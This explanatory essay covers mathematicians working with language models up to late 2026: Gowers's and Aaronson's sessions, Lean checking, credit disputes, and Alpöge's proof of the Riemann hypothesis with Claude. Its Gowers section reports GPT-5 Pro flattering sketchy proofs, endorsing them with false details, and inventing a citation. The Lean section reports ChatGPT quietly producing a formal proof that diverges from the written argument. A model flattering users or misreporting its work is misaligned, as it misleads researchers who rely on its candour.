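# Large language models as research collaborators: what human guidance contributes

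## What research with a language model involves

A large language model, or model for short, is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers requests written in ordinary language, mathematics or code. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. Mathematicians and other scientists now use models throughout their research, for tasks ranging from finding a half-remembered theorem to proving a new one. The person's share of the work varies a great deal. Some researchers spend days discussing a single conjecture with a model, while others type in the problem and wait for a proof. Checking whether a result is correct is usually easier than establishing whether the person's ideas changed it.

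### Prompts, chats and agents

A model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the text before it. A prompt is what a person gives the model in one turn, such as a question, instructions, a paper or a draft proof. The context is all the text the model is working from at that moment, including the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation and the output of any searches or programs it has run. The context has a maximum length. The answer depends only on the context and what the model learned in training, so a person who wants the model to build on a partial result has to make sure the context includes it.

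Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT in October 2025 to work on a problem that had been open since 1983. The problem was whether a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function always converges. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained correct and useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt and put the good parts into the next prompt. After about twelve hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result followed a few days later.

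Early chat models went straight to the answer, so a mistake at the start tended to persist. Reasoning models first write out their working at length, often hidden from the user, and can try an approach, drop it and start again. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever patterns led to successful answers. The effect became clear in July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. OpenAI's entry, a general-purpose model, worked through the contest's two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without internet access or code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a company statement that Google used a mode that explores several possible solutions at once and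 combines them before answering.

In a chat, the person reads each answer and decides what to ask next. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, running code and searches, and it may assign parts of the work to other agents, called subagents. A run can last hours or days. In the same month as Ryu's experiment, a group of mathematicians ran AlphaEvolve overnight on a question about permutations and looked at the output in the morning. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a model writes short programs and a selection procedure keeps and varies the best ones. Anthropic's conversion of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form took 11 days and came to 13 million lines, a figure from *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Nobody can read along with a run of that size. The person influences the work mostly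 through the instructions at the start and what happens to the output at the end, although some systems let a researcher redirect the work while it is going on.

### The steps of a research project

A research project involves choosing a problem, finding an approach that might solve it, carrying out that approach, checking the result, writing it up, and understanding it well enough to explain and reuse it. The steps overlap, and people regularly go back to another step when one goes wrong. A person or a model can do any step, or they can pass it back and forth.

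Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues had noticed a surprising regularity in examples of how spheres sit inside certain geometric spaces. With two mathematicians then at Google DeepMind, they gave a simple case to systems built on Gemini and got back a proof clear enough to follow line by line. When they read it, they saw how a much more general argument should go. They sketched that argument, and the model filled in the details at their request. People chose the problem and the model carried out most of the proof, but it is harder to say who came up with the approach. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked when he told Quanta Magazine the story. He thought he would have found the proof himself, given enough time, but then said he wasn't sure.

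In the permutation project, by contrast, the model's output became a result only because people worked out what it was. AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the mathematicians, noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of items was a power of two. The group studied the short version and found that the objects it built were cubes in many dimensions, a structure that nobody had asked for and that had gone unnoticed for about fifty years.

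Guidance here means mathematical or scientific input from a person that changes what the model tries. Encouragement alone does not count, even though Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University found that AlphaEvolve seemed to do better with phrases such as "You can do this" in the prompt, for reasons he could not explain. In a hands-off run, the person states the problem and adds no guidance before the result, but people still pick the problem and decide whether the output is worth keeping. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), recommends recording the human part as a history of interventions. This history would show who supplied definitions or references, who chose among the branches, who checked the earlier literature and who wrote the text, most of which a label of "human" or "AI" leaves out.

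### Proofs, and what Lean guarantees

Stepan Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's strict definition of a proof as a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and the statement that Aⱼ implies the new one. Almost nobody writes proofs this way. Mathematicians leave routine steps out of journal articles and rely on trained readers to supply them, which saves a great deal of time but occasionally lets an error through.

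Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite. Until recently, people had to translate written proofs into such languages by hand, which was slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026 models became able to do much of this translation, and a large part of the mathematics from AI companies now comes with Lean code.

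Lean code is worth having. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026 and soon withdrew three over a sign error, none of which had come with Lean code. But "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to, as Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

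A person has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes down a version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement still compiles, though any proof of it would fail. An expert can spot this error in two lines of code, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of new definitions, and very few people can vouch for those. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Compiling can also be an obstacle. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so he compiled it on a 96-core computer that Anthropic lent him.

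Lean has bugs, though they are rare. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records the repair of a flaw in the kernel, the core program that checks proofs. The flaw could have let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. It was found after Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof of November 2026 passed all four of Buzzard's tests, with several such checkers in agreement.

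None of this guarantees that a written proof accompanying the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of this, which wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of those in the written proof. They found milder mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. For example, one written estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean estimate needs five. They do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code cannot show it to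 be right.

A Lean check also does not show that a theorem is new, or that anyone understands why it holds. That understanding comes from digestion, in which people come to understand, simplify and reuse a proved result. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, treats digestion as a separate and slower stage.

### From 2024 to November 2026

In 2024 models gave occasional help, mostly with finding references. Two specialised Google systems earned 28 of 42 points at that year's Olympiad, after experts had translated the problems into formal languages for them. Scientific American was therefore slightly unfair when it reported on the 2025 Olympiad and wrote that AI systems had until that year failed "spectacularly" at such problems. By autumn 2025 general models were supplying useful lemmas, the intermediate results used to build a proof, as they did for Ryu. Johannes Schmitt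 of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich said that models had become "good conversation partners" that year, despite constant mistakes.

By spring 2026 models were producing research results with little guidance. First Proof, a project that tests models on research questions whose answers its contributors have never posted online, gave ten problems to four AI systems, using models that were public by 28 May. Expert referees gave at least one system a passing grade on seven of the ten. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, wrote in October that a model could produce a decent result within an hour, with minimal or no human intervention. OpenAI released papers that month on 372 open problems, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports the company's statement that most of the results came from a single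 prompt to a single agent. The hardest problem of the year, however, appears to have taken much more guidance. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a description of that work as months of repeated, expert-guided effort.

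In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now verify their own papers. Buzzard, who published the piece, added that he would probably not have believed it in 2024.

### Why the published accounts are hard to read

Most of what is known about working with models comes from single cases described by the people who did the work. Tao complains of severe reporting bias, with researchers and companies announcing successes and keeping quiet about failures. They often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. In the spring he had described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" to Quanta Magazine.

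The missing attempts matter most to anyone judging how well a method works. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. The October release was better in this respect, since OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems. Jiang and colleagues warn against dividing 372 by 4,000 to get a success rate of about 9%, because OpenAI selected and grouped the outputs before publishing them. The company's prompts are also mostly unknown. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

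Human help can make a result harder to interpret, even in a test meant to exclude such help. OpenAI ran an internal model on the first set of First Proof problems in February 2026, and The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes this as a "chaotic sprint" with human prompting that broke the rules. Even a correct proof produced this way is poor evidence of what the model could do alone.

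The companies that sell models wrote many of the accounts of this kind of research or took part in the work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from a model that outsiders could not use, and DeepMind staff worked on both the sphere project and the permutation project. Ryu took a job at OpenAI a few months after sharing his paper. None of this makes the theorems doubtful, because anyone with enough patience or a large enough computer can check a proof. But outsiders have no comparable way to check who suggested what, or how many attempts failed first, unless somebody publishes the full record of the exchange.

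First Proof avoids several of these difficulties by using unpublished questions and outside referees and by stating its costs, which were tens or hundreds of dollars per problem in its second set. However, it measures how well AI systems perform on problems that people have already chosen and stated. To measure the effect of guidance, someone would have to give the same model the same problem several times with a person's ideas and several times without them, but a mathematician who has just solved a problem has little reason to give it to the model again without helping.

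## How it compares with working with a colleague

Nobody has run such repeated trials, so the most useful comparisons come from people who have spent decades working with other mathematicians. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at the Collège de France and the University of Cambridge, wrote one in autumn 2025. His account of two sessions with GPT-5 appears in the collection *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). Half of its 14 authors list OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, as an affiliation, but Gowers does not. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says he has had early and free access to the company's models but has never taken payment from it.

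### Looking for a compact set

Gowers was studying a rule T that turns one function into another. He wanted to show that applying T repeatedly to a certain function f gives a sequence f, Tf, T²f, … that converges. Given what he knew about T, he only needed to show that some subsequence converges. One way to do this is to show that the whole sequence lies in a compact set, meaning a set in which every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set.

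He had reason to believe the functions would all die away about as fast as a Gaussian, or bell curve. A set of functions that all lie below a fixed Gaussian need not be compact, because the functions can oscillate faster and faster. Fast oscillation shows up in the Fourier transform, which records how much of each frequency a function contains. So he asked GPT-5 whether the set becomes compact if each function and its Fourier transform must both lie below a Gaussian.

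After 22 seconds GPT-5 produced a proof that used the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which Gowers had never heard of. The lemma is a test for compactness that requires, roughly, that all the functions be small far from the origin and that none of them change much when shifted slightly. A Gaussian bound on the functions ensures the first condition, and a Gaussian bound on their Fourier transforms ensures the second by ruling out rapid oscillation. Gowers looked the lemma up and found that it was real. He estimated that the answer had saved him one to three hours.

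Gowers was working on the project with two research students, one of whom noticed that the condition was too strong. By Hardy's uncertainty principle, if a function and its Fourier transform both lie below the standard Gaussian, the function has to be a multiple of that Gaussian. GPT-5 had therefore proved something about a set with almost nothing in it. Gowers could realistically hope only for a bound by a wider Gaussian, Ce^(−cx²) with c less than ½.

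Gowers asked GPT-5 about the weaker condition, and it quickly answered that compactness fails, with the Hermite functions as the counterexample. Each Hermite function is a polynomial times the standard Gaussian, so it eventually drops below any wider bell curve. He believed the counterexample worked until he was writing the episode up, when he realised that one curve would have to lie above all the Hermite functions at once. GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of the model, gave him a short proof that no such curve exists. The average of x² over the nth Hermite function is n + ½, which grows without limit, but it would have to stay bounded if all the functions lay under one fixed curve.

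GPT-5 Pro then answered that the set was compact after all, citing a "semigroup version" of Hardy's principle that it did not state. When Gowers asked for details, it cited a paper that does not seem to exist, by an author who had written on closely related topics. After he complained, it cited a real paper that appeared to contain exactly the result he wanted, but it got the authors' names wrong. He may not have needed that result, because the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma works just as well with a wider Gaussian. The argument from the first 22 seconds therefore also settles the corrected question, though neither Gowers nor the model seems to have noticed.

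The students also objected that Gowers had assumed that applying T to a function in his set always gives another function in the set, which was not clear. The compactness result might therefore not be enough. Gowers still thought the project had taken a significant step forward, and that the exchange with the model had made it much faster.

### Graphs without large cliques

In the other session, Gowers mostly proposed ideas and GPT-5 Pro mostly refuted them. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A clique is a group of vertices that are all joined to each other. If a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined, the largest clique among n vertices usually has about 2 log₂ n members. Gowers had heard of a problem that asks for a fast algorithm that detects every graph with no clique of size (3/2) log₂ n but gives the opposite answer for almost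 all graphs. He tried to construct graphs that have no such clique but look random enough to escape detection.

He began with linear algebra. The vertices of his graph are the subsets of {1, …, n} with an odd number of elements, and an edge joins two subsets when they have an even number of elements in common. It takes one line to prove that no clique has more than n members, although the graph has 2ⁿ⁻¹ vertices. He proposed keeping only a random selection of the vertices to hide the graph's regularity. GPT-5 Pro pointed out that the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of which vertices are joined, would have rank at most n. The rank is the number of independent rows, and for a random graph it is close to the number of vertices. A computer can calculate the rank quickly.

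Gowers next tried a graph whose vertices are random directions in space, with two joined when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Only a few directions can all be that far apart, so the cliques are small. GPT-5 Pro answered that such a graph would have too many triples of vertices with no edges among them, and too many pairs of vertices with unusually similar neighbours. Gowers himself then noticed that a similar test also detects the linear-algebra graphs. A third idea, using polynomials to decide the edges, had the rank problem again unless the polynomials had enormous degree, in which case there was no obvious reason for large cliques to be absent.

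Most of these replies took seconds. Gowers now had a single explanation for his first two failures, so he reversed the problem and asked whether a graph that passes strong tests on its neighbourhoods must contain a clique of the required size. The answers didn't help, which did not surprise him, because the question was very open-ended and little is known about it.

### Aaronson's half-hour

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a similar comparison in September 2025. He and Freek Witteveen of CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, were working on QMA, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a quantum computer can check a proposed proof with a small chance of error. Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery had recently shown how to make the chance of rejecting a correct proof as small as 1/exp(exp(n)). Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that no method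 of the same general kind can do better.

They had a large matrix E(θ) that varied with a number θ, and they needed to show that its largest eigenvalue could not start near 0 and then stay absurdly close to 1 for a long time. As Aaronson, in *The QMA Singularity*, tells it, GPT5-Thinking spent five minutes on this and gave him a confident answer that he could see was wrong. He explained how he knew, and the next attempt was better. After a few more rounds, and within half an hour, the model suggested looking at

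Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ)),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. If any eigenvalue gets close to 1, its term becomes huge. The sum is also a ratio of polynomials in θ of limited degree, which restricts how it can behave. The two men checked the argument without the model's help, and it worked.

Aaronson thought they would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two, but wrote that he would have called the idea clever if a student had brought it to him. He compared the exchange to talking to a graduate student. When a reader objected that the comparison was disheartening, he changed it to "grad student or colleague".

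### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

A language model can answer technical questions within seconds at any hour, which no colleague can do. It is hard to say how much time this saves, because Gowers and Aaronson were both guessing how long they would have taken alone. The saving also depends on how quickly the person can recognise a bad answer. Sam Hopkins, who commented on Aaronson's post, described similar exchanges that ended in arguments with hidden bugs, which took so long to find that he usually lost research time.

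The range of a model's knowledge is probably the larger advantage. Goldberg (2026) points out in *Mathematics and AI* that models have taken in the whole past literature of mathematics, which no human mathematician can do. The function that rescued Aaronson's proof is a good example. Hopkins recognised it as a relative of a standard tool in the theory of random matrices, and another commenter, Sasho Nikolov, knew it from work on this kind of eigenvalue problem. Aaronson agreed that it "should have" been obvious, and would have been if he had asked the right experts, but a researcher has to know who they are. Gowers likewise found models most helpful on problems a little outside his own field.

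A colleague's wrong ideas can be useful too. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood wrote papers together for decades, and according to their friend Harald Bohr, one of their rules was that it did not matter whether what one wrote to the other was right or wrong. Gowers has also found wrong ideas useful when working with models, and calls this the "That clearly doesn't work ... but wait a minute!" phenomenon. A correct idea can also prompt a better one. After reading Aaronson's post, a commenter, Phillip Harris, suggested using the determinant det(I − E) instead. When Aaronson added an update, he and Witteveen were still checking the details, but they thought the suggestion would simplify their argument and solve one of their open problems.

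Hardy and Littlewood could be relaxed about errors because each could count on the other's candour. Gowers's students told him about his mistakes without being asked, but he could not count on the same candour from GPT-5 Pro. It wrote that it liked each of his graph constructions before showing why the construction failed. This praise was harmless because the refutation followed. But when he offered only a sketch of a proof, the model tended to write that it worked and to supply supposed details that turned out to be wrong when he read them closely. The model was therefore a good critic of proposals precise enough to refute, but a poor one at the early stage, when a mathematician might most want to hear that an idea is hopeless.

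The students also knew what the compact set was for. Someone had to remember the original problem during the discussion of Gaussians to notice that T might lead out of the set. A model can use whatever is in its context, but a new session starts without the months of shared work that a research student brings to a meeting. The model may also learn less from that work than a student would. According to DOsinga's *The world this wiki*, Gowers observed in April 2026 that models struggle to apply what they learned on one problem to another, though this is a weak source because it is a machine-written digest of The Economist.

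Working with other people can also matter to someone personally. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Paul Erdős's problems, added a comment section in August 2025, using code he had ChatGPT write. Strangers began to have detailed mathematical discussions there. One of the most active, Wouter van Doorn, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that "it's honestly changed my life".

### When help amounts to authorship

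Gowers has a rule for deciding when he should be a joint author of a PhD student's work. A useful idea he has while discussing the problem with the student is not enough if it simply comes more naturally to him than to the student. To become an author, he has to spend time struggling with the problem, which he does only if the project is officially joint, and in the process find an idea that takes more than standard expertise he happened to have.

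In 2025 Gowers applied the rule to GPT-5, with himself as the student. He found it extremely useful that the model could act as a knowledgeable supervisor, but nothing it had done for him would have led a human mathematician following the same convention to ask to be an author. This seems right for both sessions, since the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma is standard knowledge for someone in the right field, and Gowers expected that he would have found the model's observations himself before long.

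Other collaborators have shared credit much more freely. Hardy and Littlewood agreed that a paper could carry both their names even if one of them had contributed nothing to it. In 2009 Gowers started the Polymath project, in which anyone could post partial ideas about a problem on his blog. Within weeks the participants found a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics, which they published under the collective pseudonym D. H. J. Polymath. Such arrangements work because the people trust each other and stand behind the result together, which a model cannot do. When GPT-5 Pro invented a reference, Gowers had to catch it, and his reputation would have suffered if he had printed it.

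His rule is also hard to apply to a model. A long struggle suggests that an idea was hard for a person to find, but a model can make many attempts in a few minutes. It has also learned from so much of the literature that almost any idea might count as standard expertise. Gowers (2026) acknowledges the difficulty in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, writing that when a model produces something that looks like the result of deep thought, nobody can be sure that it did not take the thought from someone else's paper.

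In 2025, Gowers wrote that models were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. That was out of date by the following May, when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro improved a result about sums of integers with no mathematical input from him. The model built on work by Isaac Rajagopal, who called its idea original and clever. If Rajagopal is right, the idea meets the part of the authorship rule that requires more than standard expertise. In July, Gowers reported in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that GPT 5.6 Pro had solved two problems he was fond of and had thought hard about, each from a single prompt by a younger collaborator. He found this strange and "not particularly pleasant", though he was also pleased to see the problems solved, and he compared it to the feeling he has when another mathematician solves a problem he likes.

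In 2025, Aaronson wondered how long models would remain at the stage of helping people who already knew what they were doing. In May 2026, his post *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* discussed an OpenAI model's refutation of a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart (Aaronson). The Decoder suggested that month that Terence Tao's earlier description of models as "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" research assistants was also out of date.

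The models improved unevenly, however. In August 2026 Gowers still thought that they lacked a good mathematician's "nose", or sense of which approaches are worth pursuing. When he discussed open problems with GPT 5.6 Pro, it often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower and more precise one. This sounded promising until it had happened five times with no obvious progress, by which point a human colleague would probably have changed the subject. Gowers suspects that models have less need of a nose because they can try so many approaches, but he expects them to acquire one anyway, perhaps within a year or two.

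### Who gets the credit

As models began to supply the main ideas, Gowers considered how much credit the person deserves. In his May 2026 post, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, he imagines a mathematician who solves a major problem in a long exchange with a model. The mathematician provides useful guidance, but the model does all the technical work and supplies the main ideas. Gowers doesn't think we would regard the solution as a major achievement of the mathematician.

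This is Gowers's rule for supervisors with the roles exchanged. A supervisor who gives good advice in a conversation does not become an author of the student's theorem, so a person who gives good advice to a model should not get credit for the model's theorem. But in the same post, Gowers also suggests that a beginning PhD student could aim to prove something with a model that the model cannot prove alone. By that standard, guidance matters a great deal whenever the model would have failed without it, even if every technical idea came from the model. A single well-chosen hint could be a real achievement. This standard is difficult to apply because somebody would have to find out what the model does without the hint.

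He concluded that the era in which people could hope to have their name attached to a theorem for ever "may well be close to its end". A graduate student who read the post wrote in an online discussion that it had made them sad, because a little immortality had been part of the attraction of research.

The Leiden Declaration, a statement on mathematics and AI with more than 3,000 signatures, takes a firmer position. It asks mathematicians to affirm that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. Gowers attended the workshop that produced it but did not sign. He asked what this could mean for the unit-distance problem. People had explained the model's proof beautifully, but nobody had credited a human with the solution, and he thought nobody should. He argued that if a model finds a proof and a computer checks it, there may be nothing left for a person to take credit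 or responsibility for. That goes a little too far, because someone still has to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem.

Gowers proposed a new way of sharing credit. In his example, one person gets a model to solve an important open problem with a single prompt, and another works to understand the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it. Gowers thinks the second person should get most of the credit, in the form of the gratitude people feel towards the writer of a beautiful textbook. He doubts that his proposal will last, because he sees no reason why a future model could not write the textbook as well. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a similar call from Tao for mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about exposition, refereeing and finding the right proof.

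Journals are unlikely to settle how much of a paper is human work. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker writes that a consensus is emerging on the editorial boards he belongs to that they should judge the mathematics, not how much of it came from AI. He agrees, but points out that hiring, tenure and prize committees have long used publications to measure a person's ability. Someone will have to work out the human share, and he does not know who.

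Mathematicians whose ideas a model builds on also have a claim to credit. OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem set off a debate about how to divide the credit between people and machines (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Baker wrote that the result felt to him like a loss, partly because much of the news coverage left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who contributed key ideas. They did not have to take part in OpenAI's work to have a claim. Gowers similarly thought Rajagopal deserved plenty of credit for the framework that ChatGPT had used.

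The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came close to the case Gowers had imagined. Levent Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Wikipedia's article on the result is nevertheless called "Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis". Gowers's answer depends on who had the main ideas, which Alpöge's remark does not settle.

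## Choosing the problem and the line of attack

Alpöge also explains in his announcement which decisions were his. Most were about where to look for a proof, and such decisions can determine the outcome before the model does any work.

The simplest choice is whether to ask the model to prove a statement or refute it. A model that tries to prove a false statement will at best fail and at worst produce a convincing mistake. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes two well-known results of 2026 that went against what most mathematicians expected. An OpenAI model refuted the unit-distance conjecture in May, and in July Alpöge refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed. Anyone who had asked only for a proof of either conjecture would have got nothing of value, however good the model.

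The line of attack, meaning the type of argument that might work, is harder to choose. The Riemann hypothesis had many possible lines of attack. Alain Connes's survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes entire theories that grew out of attempts to prove it, with connections to subjects as far apart as algebraic geometry and quantum physics. Even a model that can draw on all of this literature may have no good reason to start in one part rather than another. Alpöge started with a simpler version of the problem that mathematicians had already solved.

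### The hypothesis in a finite setting

Primes become rarer among larger numbers at a predictable average rate, and the Riemann hypothesis limits how far they can deviate from that rate. More precisely, if we add log p for each power of a prime p up to some number X, the total is close to X. The hypothesis amounts to the claim that the total differs from X by hardly more than √X.

In the simplified setting, a finite number system with q members replaces the ordinary numbers. If q is prime, this is arithmetic with remainders after division by q. Mathematicians count the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 instead of counting primes. There are about q solutions, and the finite version of the hypothesis is that their number differs from q by at most a fixed multiple of √q. André Weil proved this for curves in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne proved a far more general version in the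 1970s.

Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof for many curves in 1969. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero there many times over. The polynomial (x − 3)⁵, for example, has a zero of multiplicity five at x = 3. A polynomial's degree D limits how many zeros it can have, even when each zero counts as often as its multiplicity. So if there are N solutions, and each is a zero of multiplicity m, then Nm ≤ D. In Stepanov's method D is roughly mq + c(m² + q), where c depends only on the equation. Dividing by m gives

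N ≤ q + c(m + q/m).

If c ≥ 1, setting m = 1 makes the error term at least q, so the bound is useless. The best choice, m = √q, makes the error 2c√q, as the finite hypothesis requires. A separate trick gives the bound in the other direction.

Taking derivatives shows whether a zero is repeated. For example, the polynomial (x − 3)⁵ and its first four derivatives are all zero at x = 3. Stepanov's argument is hard to use on ordinary primes because there is no obvious way to differentiate a number such as 7.

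### What Alpöge brought and what Claude supplied

As a student, Alpöge secretly planned to attack the Riemann hypothesis one day, and he tried to learn every tool that might help. The timeline of the proof in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers only about six weeks. It begins on 6 October 2026 with a determinant related to Stepanov's method, which OpenAI had just announced, and ends on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis. The "months" in many accounts seem to include other problems that Alpöge and Claude had worked on.

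OpenAI's October release contained hundreds of papers that any mathematician could read. Alpöge says he immediately recognised one of the arguments as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. Recognising this was itself a contribution, and it depended on what he already knew.

In the second half of October, Alpöge had another idea, a very short new proof of the finite hypothesis. He sums it up in the equation qN = Mᵏ + R. Here M is the error to be bounded, k is a whole number that can be as large as one likes, and N now counts solutions of a more elaborate equation. In outline, qN and Mᵏ have opposite signs, so they cannot cancel, and Mᵏ can be no larger than the remainder R. R is about (√q)ᵏ times a factor that does not grow with k. Taking kth roots shows that M is at most about √q, because the kth root of that factor approaches 1 as k increases. Once he had this argument, Alpöge was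 convinced that the Riemann hypothesis itself would be proved.

Alpöge planned to combine the two ideas and find a setting in ordinary number theory where both would still work. He writes that he guided himself and Claude to "the right situation analogous to that toy setting", which lay in the theory of automorphic forms. These are functions with so much symmetry that they encode a great deal of information about primes. A theta lift turns one kind of automorphic form into another. Alpöge had been looking for a determinant that would work directly with such forms. When he and Claude found one that behaved like a zero of multiplicity two, he thought they were going to succeed, since further lifts would imitate higher multiplicities.

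Claude then suggested chaining √X lifts together for a sum over prime powers up to X, so the chain gets longer as one counts more primes. Alpöge says Claude left him in awe dozens of times, and he chose this suggestion as the example that would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. But he also asked what else the length could have been. The best multiplicity in Stepanov's proof is √q, so the analogy already suggests √X. Claude's suggestion may have been brilliant, but it is also good evidence that Alpöge had picked the right analogy.

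Making such a chain work was probably Claude's larger contribution. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, traces the difficulty to a single estimate, an upper bound on a sum over prime powers that has to hold at every point between some large number Y and Y^(3/2). The Riemann hypothesis follows from this bound by well-understood analysis. Proving the bound requires the chains of theta lifts and several other deep parts of number theory. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the main estimate to thirteen hypotheses and does not prove any of them outright.

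Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of the automorphic forms this part requires. Where Claude was the expert, he more or less paraphrased a machine-written summary, and he warns that the result might make no sense. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Alpöge doesn't claim to have supplied all of that knowledge, which few people could have done.

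In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, David Holmes, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration, lists several things that authorship traditionally combines, including having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer further questions. Alpöge had the idea that started the work and has taken responsibility for the result, while Claude appears to have done most of the writing. For now, neither is well placed to answer questions about the hardest part, because Alpöge has not mastered it and nobody can simply trust Claude's explanation.

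The account also has weaknesses as evidence. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. Specialists could not make sense of the mathematical outline, and one told Quanta Magazine that it read as if an insane person had written it. The Lean check shows that the theorem is correct, but it cannot confirm who came up with which ideas.

### Whether Claude needed him

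The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that Alpöge's guidance was essential and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof alone. He notes that Alpöge did not just ask the AI to solve the problem, and he quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics: "Levent made all the right (life) choices at the right time". According to Quanta Magazine, unlike other recent AI results, the proof also seemed to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

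Alpöge probably shaped the proof, but that does not mean Claude would have failed without him. Two attempts without his ideas come fairly close to testing this, and both offer Marcus some support. Anthropic reports that in an earlier run, which left the mathematical choices to Claude, the model did not resolve the Riemann hypothesis, though it found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. In September, OpenAI set a large system of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the agents did not prove it. However, OpenAI soon moved them to a problem about fluids, and the effort took place a month before the release that gave Alpöge his starting point.

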